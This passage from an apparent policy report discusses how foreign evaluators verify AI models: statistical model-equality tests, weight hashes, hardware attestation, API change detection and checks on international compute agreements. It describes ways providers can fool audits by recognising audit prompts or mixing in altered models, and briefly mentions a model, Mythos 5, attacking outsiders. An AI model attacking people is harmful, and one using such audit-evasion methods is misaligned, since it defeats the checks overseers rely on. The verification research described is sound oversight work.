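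Japan's, Canada's and Australia's institutes are not publicly known to have tested any of the withheld or restricted models before release. In June, Legion's Canadian developers lost access like everyone else, despite Canada's close ties with the US.

Britain's AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with Australia's institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. Such arrangements can bring methods and findings to countries that developers wouldn't approach themselves, but they also expose those countries to Britain's risk of losing access. If Australia relies on British tests of American models, a request from the US government to two companies can leave both countries without results.

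### Planning for the next interruption

UK AISI had spent nearly three years building relationships with developers, but this did not prevent the hold in September. The £120 million that the British government announced in October will pay for more testers and better tools, but it can't secure another government's permission. McBride is right that Britain can't assume it will see every important American model in time, but he goes too far in calling any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". Access returned within weeks, and much of the institute's work, including its tests of Chinese models, never depended on the US government.

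Dependence could also make an evaluator reluctant to criticize, though there is little sign of this so far. On October 23, less than two weeks after the reported reversal, AISI published its investigation of how Mythos 5 came to attack outsiders. At the time of the reversal, Narayan, who had lobbied for the institute's access, was preparing a speech saying that AI companies could not regulate themselves. A longer or more selective hold would be a harder test of an evaluator's independence.

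One response is to build models at home. RUSI mentions a group of companies, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Britain could easily get access to such a model, but it would still need to know what American models can do, because British companies and their attackers will keep using them.

Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. UK AISI can't override an export order through an agreement with Anthropic, but an agreement with the US government could prevent the order from applying. The June 26 letter is a possible model because it exempted named partners and their foreign employees while keeping the license requirement for others. Britain could ask for a standing exemption for named UK AISI staff, working through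 a secure interface, and a promise that American and British reviews will run at the same time.

The US government could still withdraw such an exemption, and it might demand something in return for granting one, such as a veto over what UK AISI publishes. But it would tell Britain directly about a withdrawal, and Britain could plan around a notice period if the agreement included one. In September, Britain had no published rule to rely on and no formal decision to appeal.

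## What an evaluator can verify about a model built abroad

Even with full access to a foreign model, an evaluator has to decide how much of the developer's account to believe. A test shows what one version of the model could do, but the evaluator needs other evidence that customers will get the same version, and separate evidence that the developer isn't withholding a stronger model.

| Claim | What the evaluator needs | What it still takes on trust |
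|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one later released | A fingerprint of the tested weights and evidence that the public service runs them | Filters and instructions that the fingerprint doesn't cover |
| The served model hasn't changed | Samples from release day and regular new ones | That testers get the same service as other customers |
| Safeguards work as described | Attacks on the live product, plus details of the filters and of who is exempt from them | Monitoring and account bans that testers can't see |
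| The developer used the stated compute and data | Training records and copies of the model saved during training | That the records are complete |
| No stronger unreleased model exists | An account of all the company's large-scale computing, and interviews with staff | That there are no hidden computers |
| The developer fixed a reported fault | The original attack, new variants of it and, ideally, the old version | Attacks that nobody tried |

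### Comparing samples from two services

An evaluator can check whether two services run the same model by comparing their answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. In their main experiments, the tester sends the same 25 prompts to both services, about ten times each, and cuts off every answer at 50 tokens. A computer then pairs up answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. It uses these counts to calculate a distance:

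distance = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

Suppose two answers from service A match in 12 positions on average, as do two answers from service B, but an answer from A and an answer from B match in 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can have a computer shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the services differ.

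In simulations, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time across several kinds of alteration. Some of the altered models were quantized copies, which store each weight less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed more than a different model's answers would have.

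*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) describes a newer and even cheaper test, which prompts a model to pick a letter, number or color. Models favor different choices, so 250 short answers were usually enough to tell 16 models apart, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. An audit cost less than five cents for the models that were priced. But with some models, a minor change of settings caused a false alarm.

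False alarms are a particular problem for government evaluators because they often test models with the safeguards off, and the customer version will answer differently for legitimate reasons. Evaluators would therefore also need to collect samples from the customer version before release and compare the public service with those samples.

A dishonest provider can also defeat these tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when only 20% of answers came from a quantized copy. A provider could also recognize the audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping their prompts secret and using ordinary customer accounts.

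Most of this research is about resellers that save money by substituting a cheaper model, so the tester can compare the reseller's output with that of the developer's own service. If the developer itself is under suspicion, the evaluator can compare only against samples it collected earlier. It can show that something changed, but not which weights the developer was running originally.

An evaluator with its own copy of the weights can run a much stricter check. A model chooses each token partly at random, and a number called a seed fixes those random choices. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) had the provider and the verifier use the same seed, and over 98% of the tokens matched. With 300 tokens, they could tell a heavily quantized copy from the original almost perfectly.

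This check would suit an evaluator that tests an open-weight model through an online service, as UK AISI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hosting companies don't all run a model equally well. Karvonen and colleagues cite Moonshot's finding that the tool use of its earlier Kimi K2 on some hosts was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version.

### Fingerprints of the weights

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one weight out of hundreds of billions produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. The evaluator can record the hash of the weights it tests. Someone then computes the hash of the weights at release, and the two should be identical.

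For an open-weight model, anyone can do the second step. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 online before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. If Moonshot had given them a hash of the weights then, they could later have confirmed that it published the same file. They could also have rerun some of their saved tests on the downloaded weights to check whether the online service had been using them.

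For a closed model, matching hashes prove only that two files are identical. The company could show the evaluator the matching file and serve customers from another. A mismatch doesn't prove deceit, because converting the weights to another format also changes the hash. Developers would have to supply a hash for each version they use, and for the system prompt and filters if the evaluator wants to check the whole system.

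### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation links a fingerprint to a running machine. Secure enclaves, which can protect a developer's secrets during a test, can also produce this evidence for outsiders. It works in three steps:

1. When the server starts, the secure hardware hashes the software and weights that the server loads.
2. It signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
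3. The evaluator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those from its own test.

If everything matches, the evaluator knows that a genuine chip loaded the model it tested. The evaluator must still confirm that customers' requests go to that chip and not to an ordinary one. The software must also be open to inspection, or outsiders can't tell what the hashed program does.

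Providers have to agree to offer attestation, which is probably a greater obstacle than lost performance. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 and found that the protection reduced total output by less than 3% when the chip handled 64 requests at once.

Attestation also requires the evaluator to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. An American evaluator might accept a signature from an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data center, but a Chinese evaluator would have less reason to accept one from an Nvidia chip at OpenAI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) warns that no single method can rule out that a highly capable adversary has tampered with a chip's design or manufacture.

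Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the weights, avoid this problem but are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a 1,000-token answer would take about a month.

### Testing again after release

These checks at release don't show how the service will behave next month. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect later changes. An evaluator sends the service the single letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of its answer. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the method compares averages. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of retraining. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at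 OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

Researchers monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. All but three affected open-weight models, so publishing the weights doesn't guarantee that a hosting company will keep serving the model unchanged. The method cannot identify what changed, and none of the companies the researchers asked would give details.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report that only 23% of the services they could reach on one large marketplace returned token probabilities. To detect changes in the rest, they look for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. A tiny change in the model can shift that split, and a tester who repeats those prompts will notice. This costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the text of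 the answers.

Even an honest developer may not know that its service has changed. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A foreign evaluator that monitored the service could have warned Anthropic without special access.

An evaluator can repeat its safety tests when it notices that a model has changed or when the developer says it has fixed a fault. To check a fix, the evaluator needs to rerun the original attack and should also try many new variants. The developer may have blocked only the original wording, and a small sample could miss the few variants that still work. Keeping access to the old version helps, because the evaluator can check that the new variants worked before the fix.

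### Three kinds of developer

How much an evaluator can verify depends on whether the developer cooperates, where it is based and whether it publishes the model's weights. The first case in the table includes CAISI's work with OpenAI, the second includes UK AISI's work with OpenAI, and the third includes CAISI's tests of downloaded Chinese models.

| Claim | Cooperating company at home | Cooperating company abroad | Uncooperative company abroad that publishes weights |
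|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hashes and attestation, if offered | The same, while its government allows it | Settled for the download, not for the hosted product |
| No later changes | Repeated tests and company records | Repeated tests and whatever records it shares | The download can't change, but the hosted product can |
| Safeguards | Attacks, internal details and perhaps inspection | Attacks and volunteered details | Full tests of the download, outside tests of the product |
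| Training | Records, with penalties for lying | Records, with weaker penalties | The model's size, but little about its data |
| Unreleased models | Staff interviews and perhaps inspection | Mostly the company's word | Press reports and intelligence |
| Fixes | Tests of the old and new versions | The same | Tests of new weights, while old copies stay in use |

The technical checks work equally well in the first two cases. An evaluator in London learns as much from a hash computed in California as an evaluator in Washington does. But cooperation abroad is more fragile, as Britain found in September 2026, and a foreign evaluator has less recourse if the company lies.

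In the third case, the weights are published, so the evaluator knows exactly which model it is testing and can measure the model's abilities as thoroughly as its own staff can manage. In these respects, an evaluator can know more about a hostile company's open-weight model than about a friendly company's closed one.

An evaluator can learn much less from the weights about how the company made the model. It can count the parameters but not the training tokens, so it can't work out the training compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters would be below the European Union's threshold if it was trained on 8 trillion tokens and above it if it was trained on 20 trillion, but the weight files would be the same size in both cases.

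Evaluators cannot tell from a model's weights what other models its developer has. Outsiders knew about GLM-5.3 before its weights came out because Z.ai had announced it. If Z.ai had instead used the model privately for six months, tests of the company's earlier releases would not have revealed this.

### What law adds

Law matters most for claims that testing can't settle, such as those about training and unreleased models. An inspector with a legal right of entry can compare a company's records with its computers and interview its staff. A sworn statement that no stronger model exists can make the signer liable for lying and gives a whistleblower a specific claim to contradict, though it doesn't prove the claim. Fines make it expensive to refuse an inspection or mislead inspectors.

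An evaluator's legal powers are weaker abroad. A British official can't enter a Chinese data center, and a court in London can do little to an executive who never visits Britain. Even the EU's AI Office would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe. Thurnherr also points out that an evaluator without legal powers may not even know what information to ask for.

A foreign evaluator could ask a company's government to check the company's answers and vouch for them. This depends on that government's honesty as well as its powers. NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that American and allied companies would more or less obey an AI treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its members did not. It also states as fact that Beijing wants AI arms control in order to cheat. That claim is harder to support, but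 the worry about enforcement doesn't depend on it. American companies face independent courts and a free press, so a violation would probably be easier to keep secret in China. A treaty that relied on each government to police its own companies would therefore reassure China more than the US.

### Verification between states

When their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). An earlier meeting, in Geneva in 2024, had stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical ones. Brookings, a Washington think tank, therefore recommends that each country send both senior officials and technical experts.

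Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the US and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training. Neither country could accept such limits without some way to catch the other breaking them. In a joint statement in July 2026, researchers from the leading AI companies said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026).

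The most detailed plan for such tools comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divide the job into checking that a country's declared uses of AI chips are true and checking that it has no undeclared ones. They propose six largely independent kinds of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
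- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The last three could start soon, but whistleblower programs and interviews depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until there is much more research.

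Cankaya and colleagues have designed one of the missing devices, which sits on the cables into and out of a data center. It hashes all the traffic and sends the other country only the hashes. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility that reruns the computation. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The device makes it hard to get the results of secret work out through the cables, but it doesn't directly stop the work. It is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

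Working demonstrations are small. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes two as of mid-2026. Amodo was building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips that combines traffic copying with Karvonen and colleagues' seed method. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, which should make its results more credible than the builders' own. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reported measurements of the current flowing into an H200, including runs that hid training inside a declared customer service. These experiments are useful, but Cankaya and colleagues want their device to work in data centers with 100,000 chips or more.

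Hidden data centers may be the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focused more on monitoring known sites than on finding unknown ones. Hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips have no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s could train a model past the EU's compute threshold within weeks and past the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's higher one in about eight months.

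Physical inspection requires no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that it can often substitute for technical methods that don't work yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes it as ready to use, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspection would also mean letting Chinese inspectors into American data centers, which American companies and spy agencies would surely resist.

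Chip exports might be an easier place to start, because the US already restricts them and wants to know where the chips go. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a method that times a chip's replies to servers in known places. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server, because light can't make a longer round trip in that time. Governments could learn from such checks before relying on similar ones in a treaty.

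Even reliable verification of chips would not show that a model is safe. Inspectors under a 1987 nuclear missile treaty used neutron detectors to tell one type of missile from another, and both sides could accept the measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is no comparable way to detect harmful AI behavior in advance. A foreign evaluator could use verification to learn which model a country trained and is using, but would still have to test the model.
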